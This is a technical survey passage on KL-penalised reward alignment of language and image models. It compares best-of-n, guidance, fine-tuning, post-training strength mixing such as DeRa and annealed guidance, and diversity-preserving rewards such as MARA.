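*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula, which many papers have treated as exact for every model, is only an upper bound. It is accurate when each output is so unlikely that the n draws are almost certainly all different. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 1,000, this error is below 0.02 nats as long as no output is more likely than one in a hundred million. Long essays easily meet that condition, but short factual answers don't. When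 Beirami and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 9B prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already considerably too high at n of about 20. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so its KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000.

The formula also overestimates the KL divergence for the poems. With ties broken at random, best-of-4 gives the ballad 34% of the time, the sonnet 38%, the haiku 25% and the limerick 3%. The average reward is 1.32 and the KL divergence is 0.50 nats, compared with 0.64 from the formula. The tilted distribution with the same average reward has β = 0.70 and a KL divergence of only 0.44 nats. It gives more ballads (41%) but also more limericks (9%), which best-of-4 rarely picks because four draws almost always include something better. In an example with three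 outputs, Beirami and colleagues also found that the two methods gave clearly different distributions but almost the same trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, the chance of beating a reference output.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change which output it selects. It is still vulnerable to a flawed reward, since a larger n also finds more outputs that score well because of the flaw.

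### Guiding an image sampler with a reward

A diffusion model builds an image over many steps, so a developer can apply the reward while the image is still forming. At each step, the sampler uses the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images, the direction in which a small change would make the current noisy image more probable. A simple formula converts the denoising network's prediction into this gradient.

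Sampling from the tilted distribution requires a different gradient, which Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, derive:

new gradient = reference gradient + gradient of log E[exp(r(x₀)/β) | x_t]

Here x_t is the current noisy image, and the average E is over every clean image x₀ that the reference model might make from it. The added term steers the sampler toward noisy images that tend to lead to clean images with higher reward. It plays the same role as the average over future text in an exact token-by-token tilt of a language model.

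With this term, a sampler can draw from the tilted distribution without changing the image model. But estimating the average accurately requires generating many finished images from each noisy one. The usual shortcut is to compute the reward of the network's predicted clean image, which is the average of all the images x_t might become, and use the gradient of that reward, divided by β.

This shortcut makes two errors. First, it uses the average reward in place of the exact term, β log E[exp(r/β)]. If a noisy image is equally likely to become a picture with reward 0 or one with reward 1, the average is 0.5, but the exact term is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1. Under a strong tilt, the exact term is close to the better outcome's reward because later steps will steer toward that outcome. Under a weak tilt, the gap is about Var(r)/(2β), and the guidance term divides this by β again, so doubling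 the reward strength roughly quadruples the error. Second, the shortcut scores an average of the possible pictures, but the average of two sharp pictures is a blur, and its reward may be a poor guide to the reward of either one.

Ouyang and colleagues guided an image model with PickScore, using both the shortcut and an estimate that takes more compute but doesn't have the shortcut's bias. With both, the images looked the same as unguided ones at low strength and had obvious artifacts at high strength, so bias is not the only problem. They also blame the reward network, whose output varies so unevenly with small changes to the image that following its gradient resembles constructing an adversarial example. They instead train a small network to predict exp(r/β) from the noisy image by least squares. The best such prediction is exactly the average that the formula requires. This regression is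 harder at small β, because at β = 0.1 rewards between 0 and 1 become targets between 1 and about 22,000.

Some rewards have no usable gradient, such as one based on an image's file size after compression. *CoDe* (Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) works with these too, because it applies best-of-n during denoising. It runs each block of B denoising steps N times with different noise, scores each result by the reward of its predicted clean image, and continues from the best one. If one block covers the whole process, this is ordinary best-of-n.

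Repeated selection produces a lot of drift for little computation. With ten blocks and N = 4, CoDe takes as many denoising steps as generating four complete images. Each block adds at most 0.64 nats of drift, so the total can reach 6.4 nats. Ordinary best-of-n would need about 1,600 images to reach that total. In a two-dimensional test with a reward centred far from most of the reference model's samples, Singh and colleagues found that CoDe needed a much smaller N than best-of-n for a similar trade-off between reward and KL.

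The theory behind CoDe includes a strength λ, equal to 1/β, but in practice the user sets only N and B. CoDe only approximates the exact tilt over finished images, for two reasons. It takes the value of a noisy image to be its average future reward instead of β log E[exp(r/β)], so its step-by-step tilts do not combine into the exact one. It also estimates that average from the predicted clean image, which is least reliable early in denoising.

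### Classifier-free guidance

The most common form of guidance in text-to-image models has no external reward. Its forerunner, classifier guidance, uses a classifier that estimates p(c | x), the probability that image x has label c. If log p(c | x) is the reward, the tilted distribution is proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)^(1/β). At β = 1, this is the distribution of images with label c, by Bayes' rule. A smaller β favours images to which the classifier gives a higher probability of having that label.

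Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to do without the classifier. They trained a model to make predictions both with and without the label or prompt, so that the difference between the two predictions supplies the gradient of log p(c | x). At each step, the sampler uses

prediction = unprompted + w · (prompted − unprompted)

where w is the guidance scale. *Generative Models* (2026) explains why this gives better images than a classifier does. A classifier can ignore most of an image as long as it gets the label right, whereas the prompted model has to account for the whole image.

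*Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) writes the distribution that guidance is meant to produce as a tilt of the prompted model, proportional to

p(x | c) · [p(x | c)/p(x)]^(w−1)

If the prompted model is the reference and the log of the ratio is the reward, the reward strength 1/β equals w − 1, so setting w = 1 removes the tilt. If the unprompted model is the reference, the strength is w. As with 1/β, a larger w usually brings outputs closer to the goal and makes them less varied. Ho and Salimans compare this effect to sampling at low temperature.

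However, the sampler draws from this tilted distribution only when w = 1. At each noise level it raises the ratio of noisy-image probabilities to a power, which is different from tilting the clean images and then adding noise. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, calculate the difference for two normal distributions centred on zero, an unprompted one with variance 2 and a prompted one with variance 1. At w = 5, the tilted distribution has a variance of 0.33. DDPM, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, gives 0.22, and DDIM, which adds none, gives 0.06. An exact tilt would need w = 8 to match DDPM and w = 31 to match DDIM. The loss of variety at a given guidance scale therefore depends heavily on the sampler.

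Guidance can also move samples less far than an exact tilt would. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solve a case in which prompted images form several clusters and unprompted images form a single normal distribution. Guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre by w, which exaggerates its distinctive features. It also pulls samples toward the one image that the sampler makes from starting noise of exactly zero. If the clusters are centred on −3 and 3, and each cluster and the unprompted distribution have unit variance, their formula puts typical samples near −8 and 8 at w = 3. An exact tilt would centre them on −9 and 9, with less spread around each. The pull toward a single image has a limit, so the collapse is only partial. Pfrommer and colleagues observed both the exaggeration and the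 pull in large pretrained image models.

Changing w, unlike changing β, requires no retraining. The same arithmetic works when predictions from a tuned and an untuned model replace the prompted and unprompted ones, so developers can adjust reward strength after training.

### Fine-tuning a diffusion model

Fine-tuning builds the guidance into the network, so that sampling afterwards costs no more than before. The penalty usually applies to whole routes from noise to image, whose KL divergence is easy to compute if the sampler adds fresh noise. At each step, the next noisy image then comes from a normal distribution. The tuned and reference networks disagree about its centre but not its spread, and the KL divergence between two such distributions is the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance. Adding this up over the steps gives the KL divergence of the whole route.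 Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, write the continuous version as the average over routes of

½ ∫ ‖u(x_t, t)‖² dt

where u is the difference between the two networks' velocities or noise predictions, multiplied by a known factor that depends on time.

The divergence of the routes splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

KL(routes) = KL(finished images) + average KL(routes to the same image)

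This is why the route penalty is an upper bound on the KL divergence of the finished images. The second part is the extra penalty for changed routes that Passaro and colleagues object to. It disappears if the tuned model reaches each image by the same mix of routes as the reference model, as happens when whole routes are tilted by the reward of the finished image. In principle, the route penalty can therefore still lead to the right distribution of images.

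The obstacle is that fine-tuning does not change the distribution of the starting noise. The optimum therefore tilts the distribution of images separately for each starting noise, instead of tilting the overall distribution once. Suppose the reference model makes a good picture (reward 1) 80% of the time from half of all starting noises and 20% of the time from the other half, and a bad picture (reward 0) otherwise. Overall, it makes good pictures half of the time, and tilting the overall distribution at β = 1 would raise this to 73%. Separate tilts at the same β raise the 80% to 92% and the 20% to 40%, for an average of 66%. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the starting noise determines the picture, and the share of good pictures stays at 50% for every β.

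Adjoint matching removes this bias by changing the noise during training. Its "memoryless" schedule adds so much fresh noise at the beginning of generation that the finished image is independent of the starting noise. Every starting noise then leads to the same distribution of images, so the separate tilts become a single tilt. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that fine-tuning must use this schedule if the model is to produce the tilted distribution whatever amount of noise is used for sampling afterwards, including none.

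Adjoint matching generates a complete route, takes the gradient of the reward at the finished image and carries it backwards through the reference model to each earlier step. The network then learns by least squares how far its prediction should differ from the reference at each step. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) points out that this backward calculation omits some terms, so it does not give the true gradient along the route but does keep the same optimum.

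Many other methods have a similar structure. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that more than a dozen ways of fine-tuning image models, including adjoint matching, PPO and GRPO, train the network toward a target of the form

target gradient = reference gradient + (1/β) · gradient of V(x_t)

V measures the reward to expect from a noisy image x_t once it is denoised. If V is β log E[exp(r/β) | x_t], the added term is the exact guidance term. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate V's gradient. Methods that differentiate the reward produce estimates that vary little, but most of these estimates are badly biased while the image is still mostly noise. Policy-gradient methods need only the reward's value, and their estimates are correct on average but vary widely, especially when the image is nearly clean.

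Developers often compensate by weakening the reward at the steps where their estimates are worst. DRaFT-K, for example, applies the reward only in the last K steps. Two methods with the same β can therefore apply the reward most strongly at different stages of the process. When Lee and colleagues gave several gradient-based methods a better estimate and restored the reward's strength at the noisy steps, rewards rose much faster, with a competitive trade-off between reward and drift. Their framework does not cover the image version of DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

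### Why published values of β are not comparable

The tilted distribution depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β, so multiplying all rewards by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' formula for the distribution omits β because the scale of the reward already determines the strength. Adding a constant to all rewards does not change the distribution, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that this is true even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

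Reward in DPO has a natural unit because, under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that the higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to comparisons with the same formula has this unit until someone rescales its output.

Some training methods rescale the reward automatically. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. In its usual form, it then divides the result by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Maximising E[r]/σ − β KL is the same as maximising E[r] − βσ KL, so the effective coefficient in the reward's original units is βσ.

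With a verifiable reward and a success rate of q, σ is √(q(1 − q)). At β = 0.04, the effective coefficient is 0.02 for a problem that the model solves half of the time, but 0.0056 for one that it solves 2% or 98% of the time, which makes the tilt 3.6 times as strong. Mroueh's result that a shared coefficient makes the best use of a total KL budget applies to the effective coefficient, so a shared β does not achieve this under GRPO. The value of σ also changes during training. As the rewards within a group become more alike, σ and the effective coefficient shrink, although β stays the same.

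Two runs that both report β = 0.1 may differ enormously in the strength of their penalty, because KL divergence can be calculated in different ways. Rafailov and colleagues report KL summed over all the tokens in a response. If a program averages over tokens instead, it divides the penalty by the length of the response, so with 500 tokens a β of 0.1 acts like 0.0002. For image models, the KL divergence between the routes that generate images can be much larger than the KL divergence between the finished images. Comparing the KL divergence that each run reached is more informative than comparing β, provided that both runs calculated it in the same way.

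## The case for changing the strength after training

Because the same β can have very different effects in two training runs, developers usually find a good value by trial and error. Some researchers accept the coefficient as the right control but object to fixing it before training starts. They would rather train once and choose the strength when the model generates its outputs.

### What it costs to choose β in advance

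Each coefficient in Jena and colleagues' sweep needed its own training run of four hours on eight H100 chips, or 32 GPU-hours. Testing eight coefficients with two image models and two reward models took 32 runs, or 1,024 GPU-hours.

The results for one model were also a poor guide to the other, because the smaller version of Stable Diffusion broke down at a high coefficient that suited the larger one. In theory, a high coefficient should keep the model closer to the reference, because it strengthens the penalty. The smaller model probably broke down because its training became unstable, which the formula for the optimum can't predict.

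### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a controller that changes β as training goes on. The developer chooses a target KL divergence, and after each batch the controller computes

error = (KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

If the target divergence is 6 nats and the model's divergence is 12, the relative error is 1, which the controller clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2% per update. At that rate, β doubles in about 35 updates. Once the divergence falls below the target, β starts to shrink.

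A controller that adjusts β to hold the divergence at a target leads to the same family of tilted distributions as fixing β, so it doesn't improve the best possible trade-off. It does solve the problem of reward scale, because multiplying all the rewards by ten makes β settle at about ten times its old value and leaves the model the same. But the developer still has to choose the target before training.

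*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives each sample its own coefficient, β₀ − A, where the advantage A is the sample's reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. When the researchers tuned the image model Stable Diffusion 3, they set β₀ to 1 and clipped A to between −1 and 1, so the coefficient ranged from 0 for the best images to 2 for the worst. The model can then move freely toward good images, while a strong penalty holds it near the reference on bad ones. Since the coefficient varies between outputs, the optimum is no longer a tilted distribution with a single β, and the proofs about that distribution don't apply. For images, the method also uses a penalty based on the Wasserstein-2 distance instead of KL divergence.

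The reward was CLIP score, a network's estimate of how well an image matches its prompt. The method, ADRPO, raised it from 29.27 to 32.97, while diversity stayed level (5.08 before and 5.13 after, with errors of about 0.5). An earlier method with a fixed coefficient, ORW-CFM-W2, reached 31.42 and cut diversity to 3.86. However, the coefficient is not the only difference between the two methods, because ADRPO also trains the model to avoid images with below-average rewards, while ORW-CFM-W2 only gives them less weight.

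The audio experiment is a cleaner comparison, because both runs used GRPO with the same β₀ of 0.04. On a test of reasoning about sounds, music and speech, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.2% with the fixed coefficient and 76.0% with the adaptive one. Fan and colleagues clipped the advantages to ±0.04. GRPO usually measures advantages in standard deviations, so most of them are far larger in magnitude before clipping. The method therefore removed the penalty for nearly all above-average answers and doubled it for nearly all below-average ones.

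### Mixing two finished models

Adaptive methods still produce a model with one fixed strength. To change the strength afterwards, a developer can combine the tuned model with the reference model. Suppose that training has reached the tilted distribution exactly, so that p_tuned is proportional to p_ref · exp(r/β). Then

p_ref^(1−w) · p_tuned^w ∝ p_ref^(1−w) · p_ref^w · exp(r/β)^w = p_ref · exp(w·r/β)

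This is the tilted distribution with coefficient β/w. Neither the reward nor β appears on the left-hand side, because the ratio between the two models' probabilities already contains the reward.

In the four-poem example, tuning at β = 1 raises the ballad's probability from 0.10 to 0.296. At w = 0.5, each poem's weight is the square root of the product of its reference and tuned probabilities. The ballad's weight is √(0.10 × 0.296) = 0.172, and dividing by the sum of the four weights gives a probability of 0.18. At w = 2, each weight is the tuned probability squared, divided by the reference probability. The ballad's weight is 0.296²/0.10 = 0.875, which gives a probability of 0.57 after the same rescaling.

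These are the ballad's probabilities under the tilted distributions with β = 2 and β = 0.5, and the probabilities of the other three poems also match. Values of w below 1 interpolate between the two models, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond the tuned one.

### Reinforcement Learning Guidance for image models

Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, apply this idea to image models. At each denoising step they run both networks and use

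prediction = (1 − w) · reference + w · tuned

This is the arithmetic of classifier-free guidance, applied to two models.

They tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after GRPO had tuned the model to write legible text inside images. Text accuracy is one minus the share of characters that would have to change to match the requested text, and a separate network rates the images' aesthetic quality.

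| w | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 54.3% | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 78.5% | 5.28 |
| 1 (tuned) | 88.6% | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 91.0% | 5.13 |
| 2.8 | 93.0% | 5.00 |

Raising w from 0 to 0.4 adds 24 points of accuracy and lowers the aesthetic score by 0.12. Raising it from 1 to 2.8 adds only 4.4 points and lowers the aesthetic score by 0.20. A user who cares more about looks than spelling can choose a lower w, which a single tuned model doesn't allow.

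On GenEval, the test of objects and arrangements, the score rose from 93.2% at w = 1 to 94.35% at w = 1.4. For a version tuned on PickScore, images made at w = 1.4 had a higher PickScore than the tuned model's images 75% of the time. Smaller gains also appeared in models tuned with other algorithms, and in filling in missing parts of images and drawing a particular subject from reference photos. Jin and colleagues report no measure of diversity, so their results don't show how much variety users lose in exchange for these gains.

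### Is mixing equivalent to changing β?

Jin and colleagues describe their guidance scale as mathematically equivalent to changing the KL coefficient, and the abstract of the ICML 2026 version repeats this. The equivalence holds for complete distributions over finished images, but the sampler mixes predictions about noisy ones. An exact tilt with coefficient β/w would add this term to the reference model's gradient at each step:

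gradient of log E[exp(w·r/β) | x_t]

If the tuned model is exactly optimal, mixing adds this instead:

w · gradient of log E[exp(r/β) | x_t]

The factor w is inside the average in the exact term and outside it in the mixed one. The two terms are equal when w is 0 or 1, but generally not at other values.

Bradley and Nakkiran's two normal distributions can represent the reference model (variance 2) and the tuned model (variance 1). With a sampler that adds no fresh noise, mixing produces a variance of 2^(1−w), while the exact tilt has a variance of 2/(1 + w). At w = 0.5 these are close, at 1.41 and 1.33. At w = 2 they are 0.50 and 0.67, and an exact tilt would need w = 3 to reach 0.50. A user who sets w = 2 to halve β therefore gets the variance that an exact tilt would give with β divided by three.

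Jin and colleagues tested their claim on a small one-dimensional example, with a two-peaked reference distribution and a reward proportional to position. The samples closely matched the predicted curves. But a linear reward is an easy case. If the reference distribution is a single normal, changing the strength shifts the distribution without changing its width, and mixing is exact.

One of their larger experiments fits the claim less well. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 tuned to make images that compress badly, and measured file size relative to the reference model's images. The ratio rose from 1.35 at w = 1 to 1.43 at w = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 at w = 3. Under an exact tilt, the average reward cannot fall as the strength increases, so either the tuned model was not the tilted distribution for this reward, or mixing did not tilt it correctly. With 180 images per setting, though,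 some of the drop may be noise.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge most of this in their discussion of limitations. They say that sampling from mixed predictions may not produce the intended distribution, that their derivation assumes a fully converged model, and that GRPO's optimum does not have the required form. The guidance scale does control alignment strength, but β/w is only a rough guide to the resulting strength.

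### The language-model counterpart

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, had already applied the same idea to text. Their method, DeRa, runs the reference and tuned models side by side. Before each token, it mixes their logits, the scores that a network turns into probabilities:

logits = (1 − w) · reference + w · tuned

They prove that tilted distributions with different coefficients are all geometric mixtures of the reference model and one tuned model, as in the derivation above. They call the token-by-token version an approximation because it rescales the probabilities after every token instead of once for the whole response.

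Suppose a response can open in two ways, each with probability 1/2 under the reference model. The safe opening always leads to a reward of 1, and the risky one leads equally often to 0 or 2. Tuning at β = 1 raises the risky opening's probability to 61%. With w = 0.5, DeRa chooses it 55% of the time, compared with 53% for a model tuned exactly at β = 2. With w = 2, DeRa chooses it 70% of the time, compared with 79% for exact tuning at β = 0.5. The model tuned exactly at the stronger setting chooses the risky opening more often because it is more likely to reach the good ending afterward, and mixing the logits doesn't fully account for this.

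Liu, Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by retraining models at several coefficients and comparing them with DeRa. In one test, on summaries of Reddit posts, they tuned a model at β = 0.1 and varied w from 0.5 to 10, which corresponds to coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. A larger language model, PaLM 2, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa and the retrained models had similar win rates even when w was above 1, and both sets of results showed that the original coefficient had been too large. The researchers also measured how often a model gives human-preferred summaries a higher probability per token than rejected ones. On this measure, the gap between DeRa and retraining widened as w increased.

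High values of w also damaged the text. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the chat model Zephyr-7b gave instructions at w = 0 and refused clearly at w = 1. At w = 10 it still refused, but words ran together. When asked to rewrite a list of arguments as prose, the model invented extra points at very low w, wrote a faithful paragraph at w = 2, and at w = 5 copied the arguments word for word and added stray fragments of code.

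DeRa may be most useful for deciding which model to train. A sweep on Zephyr-7b, originally tuned at β = 0.1, suggested that w = 0.5 would reduce conversational quality only slightly. Liu, Guo and colleagues then trained a new model at the corresponding β = 0.2. It scored 7.23 on a chat benchmark, against 7.37 for the original, and did better on school maths problems. They had to retrain only once, and the new model runs at normal speed.

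### Several rewards at once

Users may also disagree about what to reward. *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025) tunes a separate model for each reward and combines the models' predictions at every denoising step, using weights the user chooses. If the weights add up to one and each model is an exact tilt with the same β, multiplying the models' distributions, each raised to the power of its weight, gives a tilt by the weighted sum of the rewards. As before, combining predictions step by step only approximates this result.

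They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 once for ImageReward, which measures how well the picture matches the prompt, and once for VILA, which measures aesthetic quality. They compared the blend with models retrained for each combination of rewards, and with "rewarded soup", which averages the weights of the two tuned networks instead of their predictions. Each cell in the table gives the match score followed by the aesthetic score. The untuned model scored 0.22 and −0.15.

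| Weight on matching the prompt | Retrained | Blended predictions | Averaged network weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.61, 0.48 | 0.43, 0.54 | 0.24, 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0.34 | 0.70, 0.32 | 0.38, 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.90, −0.14 | 0.83, 0.03 | 0.65, −0.12 |

Combining the two scores with the user's weights gives results within 0.04 of the retrained model in every row, and slightly better in the first. Averaging the networks' parameters is clearly worse. The test was narrow, with 25 prompts about coloured objects and 32 images for each.

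A second version of the method changes β by mixing one tuned model with the reference model, as Reinforcement Learning Guidance does. Its average reward closely followed that of models retrained at each coefficient. Cheng and colleagues also derive the error from mixing, which is small when the noisy image already predicts the final reward well, as it usually does late in denoising. Their bound on the error grows as the coefficient shrinks, and they warn that the method might fail if a user reduces the coefficient drastically.

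### Scaling the weights

LoRA scaling avoids the cost of a second network. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additions to them. After training, a user can multiply these additions by a number a between 0 and 1:

weights = reference weights + a · trained additions

Setting a = 0 restores the reference model, and a = 1 gives the tuned one. Jena and colleagues explain why values in between act like a penalty. If the training loss is bowl-shaped around the tuned weights, the scaled weights minimise that loss plus c times a measure of distance from the reference weights, where a = 1/(1 + c). Halving the additions (a = 1/2) therefore corresponds to c = 1.

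This penalty applies to changes in the network's weights, whereas β penalises changes in its outputs. Two equally large changes in the weights can have very different effects on the images, so no simple formula converts a into β. The argument also depends on the bowl shape extending from the tuned weights to the reference weights, which becomes less plausible the longer the model has trained.

Cideron, Agostinelli and colleagues (2024) use interpolation differently in *Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation*. They fine-tuned MusicLM, a model that generates music from text, to reproduce the effect of classifier-free guidance without its extra computation. They trained one version for quality alone and rewarded another for variety as well. Interpolating between the weights of the two lets a user trade quality against variety while running only one network. Human evaluators rated the merged model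 above the guided original model on quality and diversity combined. Unlike LoRA scaling, this method doesn't rely on the reference model for variety, because one of the two models learned it from a reward.

### Changing the strength within one image

Jena and colleagues object to any control, whether β, LoRA scaling or a constant w, that applies the same strength throughout denoising. Early steps determine the kind of picture, and later steps fill in the details. Jena and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution that has two peaks. Sampling from a heavily noised point can end at either peak, but sampling from a lightly noised point stays at the nearer one. The reference model therefore matters most for preserving variety in the early steps.

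Their method, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), mixes the two models' predictions with a weight on the tuned model that rises from 0 to 1:

w(t) = (1 − t/T)^k

Here t counts down from T, where the image is pure noise, to 0. At the halfway point, the tuned model's weight is 0.5 if k = 1, 0.25 if k = 2 and 0.03 if k = 5. A larger k keeps the sampler close to the reference model for longer. By the end, only the tuned model has influence, so it can apply a new style without a penalty for differing from the reference. AIG is not designed to sample from a tilted distribution with any particular β.

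They compared AIG with LoRA scaling and with their sweep of KL coefficients, using both versions of Stable Diffusion and both reward models. To measure diversity, they generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts. They measured reward on separate, much larger sets of prompts. With models tuned on PickScore, AIG had the best trade-off on every diversity measure. LoRA scaling came close on FID, a common measure of the distance between two sets of images, but covered less of the reference model's range, especially with the larger model. With models tuned on HPSv2, AIG's lead was smaller. LoRA scaling usually beat the KL penalty on PickScore and lost to it on HPSv2.

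These results show that a schedule can beat a KL sweep in practice. But the models in the sweep may have fallen short of their optimum, the tilted distribution, so the results don't establish that AIG beats that distribution.

In a study by Jena and colleagues, 36 participants compared sets of nine images from AIG with sets of nine from a model tuned without any penalty. They judged which set was more varied, which looked better and which matched the prompt more closely. Across more than 1,500 votes, the paper reports a strong preference for AIG on diversity and quality, with no loss in how well the images matched the prompt. Some participants voted far more often than others, but weighting everyone equally barely changed the results. However, AIG was easy to favour because the unpenalised model had already collapsed. The study didn't compare AIG with a well-chosen β or with LoRA scaling,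 so it doesn't show whether people would prefer AIG to either.

### The price of a second model, and what it cannot restore

Methods that mix predictions run two networks at every step. Liu, Guo and colleagues say that DeRa doubles decoding time and memory, and Diffusion Blend took 11.1 seconds per image instead of 5.5. If the tuned model uses LoRA, the two networks can share most of their weights, which saves memory but not time. Averaging the weights avoids the extra time and memory, but performed worse than mixing predictions in both papers.

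Another option is to train a single new network to match DeRa's mixed probabilities, as *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) does. The new network runs without a second one, but its strength is fixed again. AIG would run only one network per step if it switched abruptly from the reference model to the tuned one. Jena and colleagues mention such a schedule but leave it to future work.

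Variety that the tuned model has already lost is a harder problem. Suppose two pictures have the same reward and are equally likely under the reference model. Every tilted distribution keeps them equally likely. But training may collapse by accident onto one of them, making it a million times as likely as the other. Mixing then scales that ratio as if it came from a difference in reward. At w = 0.5, the favoured picture is still a thousand times as likely. At w = 0.1, the ratio is about four to one, but the user has also given up nine-tenths of the reward strength. Extrapolating to w = 2 makes the ratio a trillion to one. If the tuned model gives a picture a probability of exactly zero, its probability stays zero at every w above zero.

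AIG partly avoids this, because the reference model chooses the broad kind of picture before the tuned model has much influence. The tuned model still has to finish an image of a kind it might never have started. Jena and colleagues point out that AIG works only if every kind of picture the reference model makes has a high-reward version nearby. That is usually true when the reward is mostly about style. But if the prompt asks for three dogs and the early steps have laid out two, the later steps may be unable to add another. AIG did not significantly improve how well images matched their prompts.

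## The case that the objective itself narrows the output

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that much of the loss of variety in training comes from the usual objective, whose optimum often has little variety. If so, more computing power or a better optimiser would only bring the model closer to collapse. Training can also lose variety by accident, for example when it settles on one of two equally good pictures.

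They consider a distribution diverse if it gives every high-reward output a high probability. They test the tilted distribution against this standard by comparing two outputs at a time.

### The odds between two outputs

Dividing one output's tilted probability by another's cancels Z. Taking logarithms gives

log[p*(a)/p*(b)] = log[p_ref(a)/p_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

Anyone who knows the rewards and the reference probabilities can therefore calculate the odds that ideal training would produce.

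If the reference model gives a and b the same probability, the odds between them depend only on the reward gap and β. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the odds in favor of the higher-reward output are e^100 to one, or more than 2.6 × 10^43. At β = 0.1, the same gap gives odds of only 2.7 to one. Learned reward models rarely give two outputs the same score, and a small difference may be just noise. At a very small β, that noise determines which output the model produces.

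If a and b have the same reward, the second term is zero and the odds stay the same as in the reference model at every β. Correct answers usually do have the same reward when the reward is verifiable. Suppose the reference model writes one correct proof 99 times as often as another. Lowering β makes wrong proofs rarer, but the odds between the two correct ones stay at 99 to one. A user would need to sample about 230 correct proofs for a 90% chance of seeing the rarer one.

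If both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, the two outputs are equally likely at exactly one value of β:

β = [r(b) − r(a)] / [log p_ref(a) − log p_ref(b)]

In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, answer a has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, while answer b has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. At β = 0.15, a is still 1.3 times as likely as b. At β = 0.10, b is 1.8 times as likely as a, and at β = 0.01 about ten billion times as likely. When they trained models at these settings, the preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10, as calculated. The choice of β thus determines whether the model favors a common, decent answer or a rarer, better one, and the model produces both regularly only near the balance point.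 With three or more good answers, usually no single β balances them all.

### Why forward KL does not solve the problem

A popular proposal is to penalise the forward KL, KL(p_ref || p), instead. This penalty becomes infinite if the tuned model gives zero probability to an output that the reference model can produce, so it seems certain to preserve diversity.

This intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. Fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks by minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL stretches it across both. But a flexible model can reproduce both peaks, and both divergences are zero when it matches the target exactly. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that maximising reward with a forward-KL penalty is not, in general, the same as minimising the forward KL to any fixed target.

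To find the optimum of E[r] − β KL(p_ref || p), they set its derivative with respect to each output's probability equal to a shared constant Λ:

r(x) + β · p_ref(x)/p(x) = Λ, so p(x) = β · p_ref(x) / (Λ − r(x))

Λ is slightly above the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. Two outputs with the same reward have the same denominator, so the odds between them are again the same as in the reference model.

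A difference in reward shifts the odds between outputs much less under forward KL than under reverse KL. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, the odds at β = 0.001 are about 200 to one under forward KL, rather than e^100 to one. Even so, the model would produce the slightly worse output only about once in 200 samples. Developers may not always know which penalty they are using. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have accidentally estimated the forward KL when its designers meant to use the reverse.

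### Raising the reward of rare good answers

Since the rewards and the reference probabilities fix the odds, a developer can choose rewards that give the desired odds. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good output and takes as the anchor, z, the good output that is most likely under the reference model. Each good output y then gets the reward that balances it with the anchor:

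new r(y) = r(z) + β · [log p_ref(z) − log p_ref(y)]

Outputs below the threshold keep their original rewards. In the tilted distribution, the weight of a good output becomes

p_ref(y) · exp(new r(y)/β) = p_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β)

because p_ref(y) cancels. Every good output therefore has the same probability as the anchor. The change in reward can be small. At β = 0.01, an output 100 times rarer than an anchor with the same reward gets a bonus of 0.01 × log 100, or 0.046.

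MARA adds only two lines of code to the training loop, which picks the anchor from each batch of samples. It doesn't need a model to judge whether outputs differ. It also gives every output above the threshold the same target probability, even if one is mediocre and another is excellent.

### How well MARA works

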